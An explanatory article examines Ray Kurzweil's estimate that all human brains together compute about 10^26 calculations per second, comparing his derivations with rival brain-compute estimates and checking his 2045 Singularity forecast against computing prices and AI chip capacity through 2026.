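# Kurzweil's estimate of the combined computing power of all human brains

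## What Kurzweil claimed and what the units mean

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who has been forecasting technology in books since the 1980s. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicts that computers will match the human brain and then far surpass humanity as a whole. He describes the Singularity as a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", and on page 136 he sets its date at 2045.

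To estimate when machines would overtake humanity, Kurzweil calculated the combined computing power of all human brains. He multiplied his estimate for one brain, about 10^16 calculations per second, by an assumed population of 10 billion (10^10) to get 10^26 calculations per second. He gives the calculation in note 61 to chapter 3 and on page 494, in the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005).

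The number 10^16 is a one followed by sixteen zeros, or 10 quadrillion, as Kurzweil (2005) wrote in *singularity q + a*. To multiply powers of ten, one adds the exponents, so 10^16 times 10^10 is 10^26, or a hundred trillion trillion. Each increase of one in the exponent is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so 10^29 is a thousand times 10^26, even though the two look similar on the page. Kurzweil aims for no more precision than an order of magnitude.

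Both numbers appear in the book. The 10^16 for one brain assumes functional simulation, in which a computer reproduces what each region of the brain does without modelling every neuron and connection in it. Kurzweil estimates that modelling the complex behaviour of each neuron and its connections would take about 10^19 calculations per second for one brain, and so 10^29 for humanity. He regards this as an upper bound. He thinks a machine might need that much to copy a particular person's memories and personality, but not to match human intelligence in general. The book calls 10^19 the "most conservative" estimate, meaning the highest, because a higher figure for the brain sets a harder target for machines.

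### What counts as a calculation

Kurzweil shortens calculations per second to cps. The book doesn't strictly define the unit, and what he counts as a calculation varies a good deal. One of his estimates for the brain comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec and counts ordinary computer instructions. In note 37 to chapter 3, Kurzweil concedes that instructions and calculations are "slightly different concepts" but treats them as close enough for a rough estimate, which is reasonable. Other differences are harder to ignore. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he counted one calculation each time a connection between two neurons operated. In the high variant of the 2005 book, he counted a thousand for the same event because he was describing the brain in finer detail.

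Kurzweil uses the unit most loosely when he credits a 2.2-pound rock with about 10^42 cps because its atoms change state that often. That is 10^16 times his figure for the human race. He knows the rock does nothing useful with this activity, and he adds a rule that an object should be rated by a simpler method if that method gives the same result. The rule is also the best guide to what he means by the power of a brain. His estimate of 10^16 cps per brain is the speed a computer would need to do the brain's job, whatever the neurons are physically doing. Humanity's 10^26 cps is the combined speed of 10 billion such computers. These figures describe capacity, which Kurzweil remarks that people use poorly, whereas machines can run at their peak all the time.

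Engineers usually rate AI hardware in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers stored in a format that can represent both very large and very small values. FLOP/s is better defined than cps, although a chip's rating still depends on the precision of the numbers it handles. Kurzweil treats the two units as interchangeable. In the 2001 essay, he described a planned IBM supercomputer as providing a million billion calculations per second and also a billion megaflops, which is 10^15 FLOP/s. Reading his cps as roughly FLOP/s therefore follows his own practice, but the equivalence is too loose for comparisons finer than an order of magnitude.

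The choice of unit matters more when estimating prices. In that essay, Kurzweil assumed that from 2000 onwards the calculations would be the simple, repetitive kind that imitate connections between neurons. He estimated that these were at least 100 times cheaper than an ordinary processor's general-purpose calculations, and that this shifted his dates by about six years. So a statement such as "$1,000 will buy one human brain by 2023" depends partly on which kind of calculation the buyer wants.

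### A speed and an amount

The number 10^26 also appears in discussions of AI, where it often describes the computation used to train a large model. Kurzweil's 10^26 is a rate, measured in operations per second, while the figure for a training run is the total number of operations the computers perform from start to finish. FLOP refers to an amount and FLOP/s to a speed, but many writers use "FLOPS" or "FLOPs" for either.

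By Kurzweil's figures, all human brains together would perform 10^26 operations in one second. A single brain, at 10^16 operations per second, would need 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to perform as many. A data centre that used 10^26 operations to train a model over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would average about 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second, equivalent to about 1,200 brains.

In note 62, Kurzweil converts his rate of 10^26 calculations per second into a total for all human thought over the past ten thousand years. He multiplies the rate by the 3 × 10^11 seconds in that period and gets 3 × 10^37 calculations.

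### The headcount

Kurzweil's figure of ten billion people is too high. Note 62 itself gives the population as about 6.1 billion in 2000, and today it is about 8.3 billion. His total would be 6.1 × 10^25 cps with the 2000 population and 8.3 × 10^25 cps with today's.

Rounding the population up to 10 billion overstates humanity's total computing power, but the error hardly matters. By the appendix's formula for how much computing $1,000 will buy in any given year, machines reach the human total about six months sooner with 6.1 billion people than with 10 billion, and about two months sooner with 8.3 billion. The figure for one brain is a far bigger source of doubt. Even the estimates Kurzweil accepts for functional simulation run from 10^14 to 10^16 cps, and his high variant is a thousand times greater again. By the same formula, raising the human total from 10^26 to 10^29 delays the date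 by about six years.

### The total from 1999 to 2005

Kurzweil had used the 10^26 figure before 2005, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), his previous book on the subject. The 2001 essay gave double that figure, but he returned to 10^26 in *The Singularity*, an interview for the website Edge that came between the two books.

| Text | One brain (cps) | All brains (cps) | When $1,000 buys the equal of all brains |
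|---|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | 2 × 10^16, rounded to 10^16 in the notes | 10^26 | between 2050 and 2060 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 essay | 2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^26 | around 2049 |
| Kurzweil, Edge interview | 2 × 10^16 | 10^26 | no date |
| *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), chapter 3 | 10^16 | 10^26 | mid-2040s in one passage, by 2050 in another |
| *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (the book's appendix) | 10^16 | 10^26 | around 2049 |

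Kurzweil's totals sometimes include a factor of two and sometimes omit it, mostly because of rounding. In the 1999 book and the 2001 essay, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second for one brain. Dropping the 2 from the total did not change his dates, because the essay and the appendix use the same growth formula, in which halving the target brings the date forward by only about eight months. "Around 2049" is therefore accurate in both texts.

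By 2005, Kurzweil had also, less visibly, changed his justification for the number. He now estimated one brain's computing power by scaling up from simulations of particular brain regions. This gave 10^14 to 10^15, which he raised to 10^16 to be on the safe side, so the total for humanity stayed the same. The new method may have supported the old number, but because he rounded up, it is hard to be sure that the old number didn't influence the new one.

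Kurzweil also changed what he compared with the human total. The 1999 book compares human brains with all the computers in existence. For 2019, its notes assume a billion machines, each as powerful as one brain, which gives 10^25 cps, a tenth of the human total. For 2029, they assume a billion machines of 10^19 cps each, which gives 10^28 cps, a hundred times the human total. In the interview, Kurzweil estimated that the machines of the time had a millionth of humanity's capacity and expected them to overtake it around 2030. He treated the human figure as constant because, he said, it would still be of the same order of magnitude in fifty years. By 2005 he was comparing humanity with the computing capacity that industry builds in a single year. On page 135 he expects that yearly output to reach between 10^26 and 10^29 cps in the early 2030s, which would equal or far exceed the capacity of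 all living human brains.

Kurzweil did not think matching humanity's combined computing power would be enough for a Singularity. He thought a profound expansion of intelligence would require much more.

### The forecast for 2045, and a common misreading

Kurzweil predicts that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps, which he estimates is the combined computing power of all human brains. He expects the world to be spending about $1 trillion a year on computing by then, so the machines built in one year would have about a billion times the computing power of all human brains. He therefore dates the Singularity to 2045.

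A common summary of the book runs these two steps together and has $1,000 buying a billion times the power of all human brains combined. That overstates the forecast by a factor of a billion. In the book $1,000 buys one humanity's worth of computing. The billion comes from the budget, because a trillion dollars contains a billion lots of $1,000. If the misreading were right, a year's output would exceed humanity by a factor of 10^18, a claim Kurzweil does not make for 2045. The slip is understandable, since the passage on page 136 mentions the thousand dollars, the trillion dollars and the billionfold excess in a single sentence. His other wording leaves less room for it: Kurzweil ties the billionfold there to the nonbiological intelligence "created in that year" and does not mention $1,000 in that connection. (The 1999 book does pair a billionfold excess with a small sum of money, one cent,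 but it gives the date as about 2099.)

*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructs the two steps separately and points out a mismatch in Kurzweil's comparison. Note 66 gives the result as 10^35 "cps per year", meaning the computing speed that new machines add in a year, not a total number of operations. A comparison with all living brains would more naturally use the combined speed of all machines running at one time, as the 1999 book did. AI Impacts expects the two quantities to be fairly similar in practice, provided that owners replace hardware every few years.

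## The figure for one brain

Because nobody can measure a brain's computing speed directly, Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, infers it from software. For each of three brain regions whose function engineers have learned to reproduce, he takes the number of calculations per second their program needs to match human performance and scales it up according to the region's share of the brain.

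### Three regions, scaled up

The retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, processes images before sending signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. According to Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, each fibre carries a signal about differences in light across a small patch of the image, or changes over time. The retina repeats this about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections of edges and motion per second. Robot vision programs took about 100 computer instructions per detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions per second to match the retina. Kurzweil puts the tissue that does this work at 0.02 grams and the brain at 75,000 times that weight, which gives 7.5 × 10^13 instructions per second for the brain, or 10^14 to the nearest order of magnitude. Moravec scaled by volume, with a factor of 100,000,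 and also arrived at 10^14.

Kurzweil's estimate from hearing relies on the work of Lloyd Watts, whose group built software versions of parts of the auditory system. The brain locates a sound partly by comparing when it reaches each ear. Watts estimated that a computer needs 10^11 cps to locate sounds as well as a person does. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so Kurzweil multiplies by a thousand and gets 10^14 again. Since 0.1 percent is a minimum, the multiplier could be smaller. If the true share were 1 percent, it would be a hundred, and the answer would be 10^13. But those regions may do more than locate sounds, in which case Watts's program covers only part of their work and the answer would be higher.

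The highest of the three figures comes from the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Researchers at the University of Texas simulated the function of a piece of it containing 10^4 neurons, and the simulation needed 10^8 cps, or 10^4 cps per neuron. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would need 10^15 cps.

Kurzweil argues that when different methods give similar answers, each supports the others. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because he scales the retina by weight and the other two regions by number of neurons. Moravec gives the retina about 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaled that way, the retina implies 10^12 cps for the whole brain, a hundredth of the published figure. (This is probably too low, since the 100 million include light-sensitive cells that capture the image and do little processing.)

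Scaling up from the cerebellum by volume instead of neuron count raises the estimate. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers puts about three quarters of the brain's neurons in the cerebellum, and the blogger polymath07 (2024), in *Will our children become cyborgs?*, gives it about a tenth of the brain's volume. At 10^4 cps each, its 75 billion neurons would need 7.5 × 10^14 cps. If every other tenth of the brain needed as much, the total would be 7.5 × 10^15 cps. The same measurements therefore support estimates from 10^12 to nearly 10^16 cps, and neither way of scaling is clearly right. Weight and volume include wiring and supporting tissue, while counting neurons treats a tiny one in the cerebellum as equal to a large one in the cortex.

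A bigger worry is that the three regions may not be typical. Engineers reproduced them early because they were among the easiest parts to understand. Moravec chose the retina partly because its function is "straightforward compared with the brain's other mysteries", and Kurzweil notes that the cerebellum repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times. None of the estimates draws on the parts of the cortex that handle language or planning. If those parts need more computation per gram or per neuron, all three estimates are too low, even though they agree with each other.

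Moravec checks his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. He finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so he counts the close match as support for the estimate. But that fraction is itself calculated from the estimate. If the estimate had been 10^16 instructions per second, the fraction would have been about one in 3,000, which might have sounded plausible too.

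### The margin on top

Kurzweil rounds up to 10^16 on the grounds that the reverse engineering of the brain was still at an early stage. The rounded figure is a hundred times the estimates from sight and hearing and ten times the one from the cerebellum. He doesn't derive this margin, but it is about wide enough to cover the uncertainty in the scaling step, so anyone who thinks the three regions are reasonably typical can accept 10^16 as a cautious figure. The margin gives less protection if the rest of the brain computes more intensively than those three regions.

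Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10^16 predates his 1999 book. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, an essay from about 1992, he used a different kind of calculation to put the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 neuron connections per second. He expected a personal "neural computer" to match it by 2012.

### Counting connections

Kurzweil's 1999 figure came from counting the signals that pass between neurons, rather than from asking what a brain region accomplishes. A signal crosses from one neuron to the next at a junction called a synapse. Multiplying the number of synapses by the number of signals each carries per second gives the total signals per second for the brain. If each signal counts as one calculation, that total is the brain's computing power in calculations per second (cps).

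Other writers have used different numbers in the same formula. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, assumed more synapses than Kurzweil and a much lower rate. Researchers at AI Impacts used an even lower rate.

| Estimate | Connections | Signals per second at each | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* | 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 |
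| AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* | 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 | 0.1 to 2 | 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 |

Most of the disagreement is about the firing rate. Kurzweil's 200 per second corresponds to the five milliseconds he says a connection takes to reset, so it is close to a maximum. AI Impacts used an average, which is lower because most neurons are silent most of the time. Replacing the 200 in Kurzweil's formula with AI Impacts' rates lowers the result from 2 × 10^16 to between 10^13 and 2 × 10^14. One defence of the higher number is that a simple program may update every connection at each time step, whether or not a signal has arrived, and would then always need enough computing power for the maximum rate. A better program would need less because it would skip the idle connections.

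The formula also needs the number of calculations per signal. The psychologist Chris Westbury (2014) counted each firing as one floating-point operation and called this a guess. In 2005, Kurzweil used a much higher number to estimate the computation needed to model each neuron in detail. Signals interact in a neuron's dendrites, the branching fibres that receive them, rather than simply adding up, and simulations of single neurons suggested about 10^3 calculations per synaptic event. With 10^16 events per second, that makes 10^19 cps, his upper bound.

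### Doing the job and copying the person

The estimate of 10^16 is for reproducing the brain's functions, while the estimate of 10^19, a thousand times higher, is for simulating its cells. Kurzweil illustrates the difference with the pancreas. Implantable devices, still in testing when he wrote, measured blood glucose and released insulin to keep the glucose level within limits. They did that part of the organ's work without simulating the cells that make insulin, and had no need to simulate them.

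Moravec's estimate uses the same kind of shortcut. It comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, since one can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. But he assumes efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, so his estimate leaves out any activity inside a group that doesn't affect its output.

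Copying a particular person requires more detail, because the person's memories and habits depend on how their neurons connect. The difference is even greater for memory. Kurzweil estimates that an expert masters about 10^5 "chunks" of knowledge in a field, that professional knowledge may be as little as 1 percent of what a person knows, and that a chunk takes about 10^6 bits to store. That makes 10^13 bits for a functioning human memory. Recording the state of every connection, at 10^4 bits for each of 10^14 connections, would take 10^18 bits, a hundred thousand times as much.

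To write the shorter program, though, an engineer has to know what the region computes. A detailed simulation doesn't seem to require this knowledge, since in principle it needs only an accurate wiring diagram and good models of neurons. Dettmers objects that such simulations, as of 2015, reproduced the brain's electrical activity without showing what the signals meant or what they were for. The functional figure is therefore the computing power needed to run a program that, for most of the brain, nobody had worked out how to write.

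### Rival estimates

Merkle used energy to set a physical limit on the brain's computing power. The brain uses about 25 watts, and he allowed 10 watts for useful computation. Many nerve fibres have an insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and a signal jumps from gap to gap. Each jump discharges a tiny electrical store, which the cell must recharge. From the store's capacitance (9 × 10^-13 farads) and voltage (0.11 volts), Merkle calculated that each jump uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules. Ten watts can therefore power at most 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

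To turn jumps into synaptic operations, Merkle needed the distance between synapses along a signal's path. A person recognises an image in about a tenth of a second. At a millisecond per synapse, a signal can cross at most 100 synapses in that time, and it travels about 100 millimetres. That suggests one synapse per millimetre, and so about 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second. This conversion is the shakiest step, but the energy calculation is still evidence against Kurzweil's old formula, because a brain in which every connection fired 200 times a second would need about ten times the energy Merkle allowed. Taking his methods together, Merkle settled on 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second. The limit covers signals travelling between neurons, not the chemistry inside them.

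AI Impacts measured the brain's communication because moving data is often the bottleneck in large computers and may be in brains too. It used traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit that rates supercomputers by how fast they trace the links of a huge random network. Counting each signal that crosses a synapse as one traced link gives the brain 18 to 640 trillion TEPS, the range in the table above. The fastest supercomputer on this test in 2014 reached 23 trillion TEPS, already within that range. TEPS don't convert neatly into cps, so the estimate is best treated as separate evidence that the brain's traffic is modest. It is also a minimum, because it ignores communication within neurons.

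Dettmers gives a far higher estimate, about 10^21 FLOP/s. He cites discoveries made shortly before he wrote, above all that dendrites produce their own electrical spikes and process information before it reaches the cell body. He compares a single neuron to a small artificial neural network with two layers of processing. Because his model leaves out the proteins and genes inside the cell, he treats its result as a lower bound.

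His criticism applies to only some of Kurzweil's estimates. He says Kurzweil multiplies neurons, synapses and 200 firings a second, which describes the 1999 method. The 2005 functional figure comes from software that does the job of a brain region, and discovering more machinery inside a neuron doesn't make that software slower. Kurzweil's high estimate already includes dendrites, which account for the factor of a thousand. The discoveries would count against the functional figure if they showed that the retina or the auditory system does useful work that Moravec's and Watts's programs missed.

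*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, gives estimates that depend mainly on the level of detail simulated. They are about 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of simplified neurons that exchange spikes, 10^22 for one that follows the electrical behaviour of each cell's parts, and 10^25 for one that also tracks the cell's chemistry. Kurzweil's 10^19 is near the low end of these estimates. It would be an upper bound only if a fairly simple model of each neuron were enough to preserve a person, and Sandberg and Bostrom left open which level is enough.

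The broadest review is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith compared estimates based on the brain's mechanisms, the functions of its regions, physical limits and communication. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software, and saw a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. Kurzweil's more cautious estimate of 10^16 is ten times the first figure, and his upper bound lies between the two.

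### What a detailed simulation costs in practice

Large simulations now give some idea of how much computing power detailed brain models need. In November 2025, a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. The model divided each neuron into many compartments. Fugaku, which is rated at roughly 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, took about half a minute to simulate one second of activity.

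Half a minute at that speed is about 10^19 operations, so the team used about as many operations to simulate one second of a mouse's cortex as Kurzweil's "upper bound" allows for one second of an entire human brain. At the same number of operations per neuron, 10^11 neurons would need around 10^23 FLOP/s. That is an overestimate, since programs rarely use a supercomputer's full rated speed and later ones may be more efficient. But the figure would have to fall ten-thousandfold to reach 10^19, so Kurzweil's upper bound looks low for a copy at this level of detail. His functional figure is unaffected, because the team was trying to reproduce the cortex's biology, not to find the program that does the cortex's work with the least computation.

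### The revision to 10^14

Kurzweil has since lowered his estimate. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he puts the brain's computation "at the level of neurons" on the order of 10^14 per second, as quoted in Goodreads' *The Singularity Is Nearer Quotes*. In his review of the book, polymath07 notes the drop from 10^16 and reports Kurzweil's view that if 10^14 proves too little, computers powerful enough to simulate the proteins in every neuron will follow soon afterwards.

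The change is less of a reversal than it appears. In *A conversation on creating a mind*, Kurzweil (2022) says that he derived 10^14 in 2005 but used a range up to 10^16 to be conservative. The text seems to date from about 2012, when he published *How to Create a Mind*. In that book he reached 10^14 by another method. He described the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as about 300 million pattern recognisers, each performing about 3,000 calculations per cycle at 100 cycles a second, which gives 9 × 10^13.

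This derivation is only as sound as Kurzweil's own model of how people think, which includes the 300 million recognisers. The lower firing rates support 10^14 better, since the old formula gives that figure if each of 10^14 connections carries about one signal per second. But by using 10^14 alone, Kurzweil gives up the margin that had covered the weaknesses in his scaling. Of his three figures for one brain, 10^16 remains the easiest to defend as a cautious estimate of the computing power needed to do the brain's work.

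Kurzweil multiplies the figure for one brain by a rounded population of 10 billion, so the choice of figure changes the total for humanity by a factor of 100,000. He maintains, however, that even a thousandfold error would delay the Singularity by only about eight years.

| One brain (cps) | What the figure stands for | All human brains (cps) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Functional simulation without a margin; Kurzweil's figure in 2024 | 10^24 |
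| 10^16 | Functional simulation with a margin; his main figure in 2005 | 10^26 |
| 10^19 | A detailed model of every neuron; his upper bound in 2005 | 10^29 |

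## The forecast that machines would exceed all brains a billionfold by 2045

Kurzweil derives the billionfold figure by assuming that in the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps and the world will spend $1 trillion a year on computing. In note 66, he calculates that this spending would add 10^12 / 10^3 × 10^26 = 10^35 cps of capacity a year, which is 10^9 times the 10^26 cps he estimates for all human brains.

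His calculation for the early 2030s uses the same budget of a trillion dollars. At 10^17 cps per $1,000, that buys 10^26 cps, his estimate for all human brains combined. He raises this to 10^29 by assuming that special-purpose chips and borrowed time on idle computers increase what $1,000 buys to 10^20 cps. Special-purpose chips are a fair addition, but borrowed time isn't, because those computers have already been built. Borrowing them makes computing cheaper for the borrower without adding to what the world produces in a year.

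### The book's prices against its own formula

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil fits a curve to twentieth-century computing prices. If S is the cps that $1,000 buys, the curve is:

log10 S = 6.00 × (20.40 / 6.00)^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11.00

The left-hand side is the power of ten, so a value of 16 means 10^16 cps. In 1900 the bracket counts as 1 and S is 10^-5. By 2000 the bracket has grown to 3.4 and S is 10^9.4. In Kurzweil's double exponential growth, the power of ten itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking, from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and eight months in 2045.

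For 2045, the exponent in Kurzweil's formula is 6 × 3.4^1.45 − 11, or about 24.4. So $1,000 buys about 2.4 × 10^24 cps, a fortieth of the figure assumed in note 66, and a trillion dollars buys 24 million times humanity's capacity instead of a billion times. The curve reaches 10^26 cps late in 2048, which Kurzweil gives as "around the year 2049", about four years after his date for the Singularity.

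| Year | Formula (cps per $1,000) | Elsewhere in the book (cps per $1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10^16 | 10^16 |
| 2030 | 3 × 10^18 | 10^19, "a village" of about a thousand brains |
| Early 2030s (formula for 2032) | 1.5 × 10^19 | 10^17, or 10^20 with special chips and idle computers; 10^19 in chapter 4 |
| Mid-2040s (formula for 2045) | 2.4 × 10^24 | 10^26 |
| 2050 | 4 × 10^26 | more than 10^26 |

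The figure of 10^17 for the early 2030s doesn't fit the others. Growing from 10^17 to 10^26 in about 13 years takes 30 doublings, or one every five months, which is faster than the formula gives for any time before 2045. Starting from 10^20 would take one doubling every eight months, close to the formula's pace for the 2040s. The jump from 10^17 is easier to understand if the later figure includes the special chips that 10^17 leaves out, though Kurzweil doesn't say that it does.

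His spending figures don't agree either. In chapter 3 he says the world spends more than $100 billion a year on computing, rising to $1 trillion by 2030, but in the appendix he says it already spends about $1 trillion. This matters less than the price, since it changes the result by only a factor of ten.

### What an error in the brain figure costs

Kurzweil claims that an error in the brain figure by a factor of a thousand would mean a delay of eight years, a factor of a million 15 years, and a factor of a billion 21 years. His notes explain that a factor of a thousand is ten doublings, which would take ten years at one doubling a year, but take only eight because the doubling time is shrinking.

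The formula roughly supports Kurzweil's claim. It passes 10^16 cps per $1,000 at the end of 2022 and 10^19 in the middle of 2031, between eight and nine years later. But the claim depends on the growth rate. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, a thousandfold error delays the date by 20 years, a millionfold error by 40, and a billionfold error by 60.

The size of the excess in 2045 also depends on the brain figure. The table uses Kurzweil's lowest, main and highest estimates.

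| One brain (cps) | All brains (cps) | Excess in 2045, note 66 | Excess in 2045, appendix formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10^24 | 100 billion | 2.4 billion |
| 10^16 | 10^26 | 1 billion | 24 million |
| 10^19 | 10^29 | 1 million | 24,000 |

With the figure of 10^14 that Kurzweil has preferred since 2024, even the formula has machines exceeding all human brains more than a billionfold by 2045. If prices had followed the formula, he could have kept both the 2045 date and the billionfold claim.

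### Prices since 2005

Computing power per dollar hasn't followed the formula. For 2024 the formula gives 2.3 × 10^16 calculations per second per $1,000, or 23 trillion per dollar. That year Honigmann (2024), in *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, a review of Kurzweil's new book, put the real figure at around 48 billion per dollar. Kurzweil gave 135 billion in a radio interview, Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), and half a trillion in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, an article about the book. These figures are about 50 to 500 times lower than the formula's.

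The middle figure fits the book best. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. Honigmann gives 12 million computations per second per dollar for 2005, and 11,200 times that is 134 billion. The 11,200-fold improvement amounts to a doubling about every 17 months for nearly two decades, but the formula called for a 475,000-fold improvement over the same period.

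Kurzweil nonetheless told Science Friday that the trend is "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means a constant doubling time. The dates in the appendix and the eight-year claim both depend on double exponential growth, which would curve upwards on such a graph. The figures in his article run from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 to half a trillion, a doubling about every 18 months. If that rate continues, $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps in about 2080.

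Figures from another source are similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, divided the performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Since 2023, performance per dollar has risen by about 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. At the end of 2025 a dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. In 8-bit arithmetic, now common in AI, that is about 1.75 × 10^14 operations per second for $1,000. The formula gives a figure about 600 times higher for the same date. Epoch's price covers only the chip, not the rest of the server.

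Nvidia's GB300, on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys 37 times as much performance. The formula predicts an increase of about 770 times over those nine years.

Performance per dollar may be improving faster than before. In an earlier study of graphics processors, the type of chip most AI runs on, Epoch AI found that it doubled every 2.5 years overall and every 2.1 years for the models used in machine learning. The newer estimate is shorter, but its margin of error runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. That was close to the formula's pace for the mid-2020s, a doubling about every 11 months, but the average since 2023 is only about half as fast.

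### The world's computing capacity in 2026

Spending has grown faster than Kurzweil predicted. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), investment in AI chips and data centres alone will approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of gross world product. Kurzweil expected spending on all computing to reach that level by 2030.

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates one H100 at 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, which together can perform about 4 × 10^22 of these operations per second. The total tripled during 2025, so that year's sales were about 13 million H100-equivalents.

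The estimate for 2026 is less exact. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that new capacity had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, sales in 2026 would be about 33 million H100-equivalents, bringing the running total to 53 million. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 giant data centres, with a capacity of about 12 million H100s, made up roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing in July. That implies a total of 44 million, which is probably too high for that month because some of the 60 were still under construction. Both methods put the stock at the end of the year near 10^23 operations per second.

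The world's AI chips have a thousandth of the 10^26 calculations per second that Kurzweil estimated for all human brains. At his figure of 10^16 per brain, that equals about 10 million brains. At 10^14 per brain, it would equal a billion, a tenth of the human population he assumed. Production in 2026, at about 6.6 × 10^22, is roughly 1/1,500 of 10^26. By the appendix formula, a trillion dollars would have bought 10^26 calculations per second this year.

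These totals are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives error ranges of about a factor of two for most chips, uses their rated speeds, and does not subtract chips that have been retired. It also leaves out ordinary computers and phones, which Kurzweil would count. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007, equal to 640 brains at 10^16 each. That capacity had been growing by 58 percent a year. At that rate it would reach about 4 × 10^22 in 2026, which is too small to change the order of magnitude of the totals.

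### When machines would reach 10^26

If new capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, annual production reaches 10^26 in about 2034, close to Kurzweil's "early 2030s". Doubling or halving the starting figure moves that date by only nine months. Kurzweil's claim that the date is not very sensitive to the estimate per brain also holds at this rate, since a thousandfold increase takes seven and a half years. Annual production would match the combined capacity of all human brains in about 2029 at 10^14 per brain, and in the early 2040s at 10^19.

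If Kurzweil's forecast came true, much of the growth would come from higher spending, whereas he expected nearly all of it to come from falling prices, on a budget of a trillion dollars. Recently, falling prices have accounted for a 1.5-fold improvement a year, and the rest has come from buyers spending about 1.7 times as much each year. They spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's quarterly figures. Continuing the trend until 2034 would require spending about $20 trillion a year on chips alone, roughly a sixth of current world output.

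If spending on chips instead settles at Kurzweil's $1 trillion a year while computing power per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year, annual production reaches humanity's estimated capacity of 10^26 around 2042. It is about four times that capacity in 2045 and a billion times it in the 2090s. Even if production kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be only about 24,000 times humanity's capacity in 2045, and that year's chips would cost about fifty times today's annual world output. On present trends, it is plausible that annual production will match humanity's capacity between the mid-2030s and the early 2040s, but not that it will exceed it a billionfold by 2045.

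Raw speed may understate how quickly useful capacity is growing. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the world's capacity for inference (running finished AI models) grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips do more inference for each operation listed on their specification sheets. However, Kurzweil's forecast is about calculations, so the 2.6-fold figure is the one to use.

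### Why a billion, and why yearly production

AI Impacts questions why the disruption should wait until machines are a billion times ahead, since in Kurzweil's account they equal humanity in the early 2030s and have the further advantages of sharing skills, remembering accurately and always running at full capacity. A billionfold lead might be the level by which something dramatic should have happened, but that would make 2045 the latest date for the disruption rather than the predicted one. AI Impacts also doubts that having some advantages would give machines an overall advantage.

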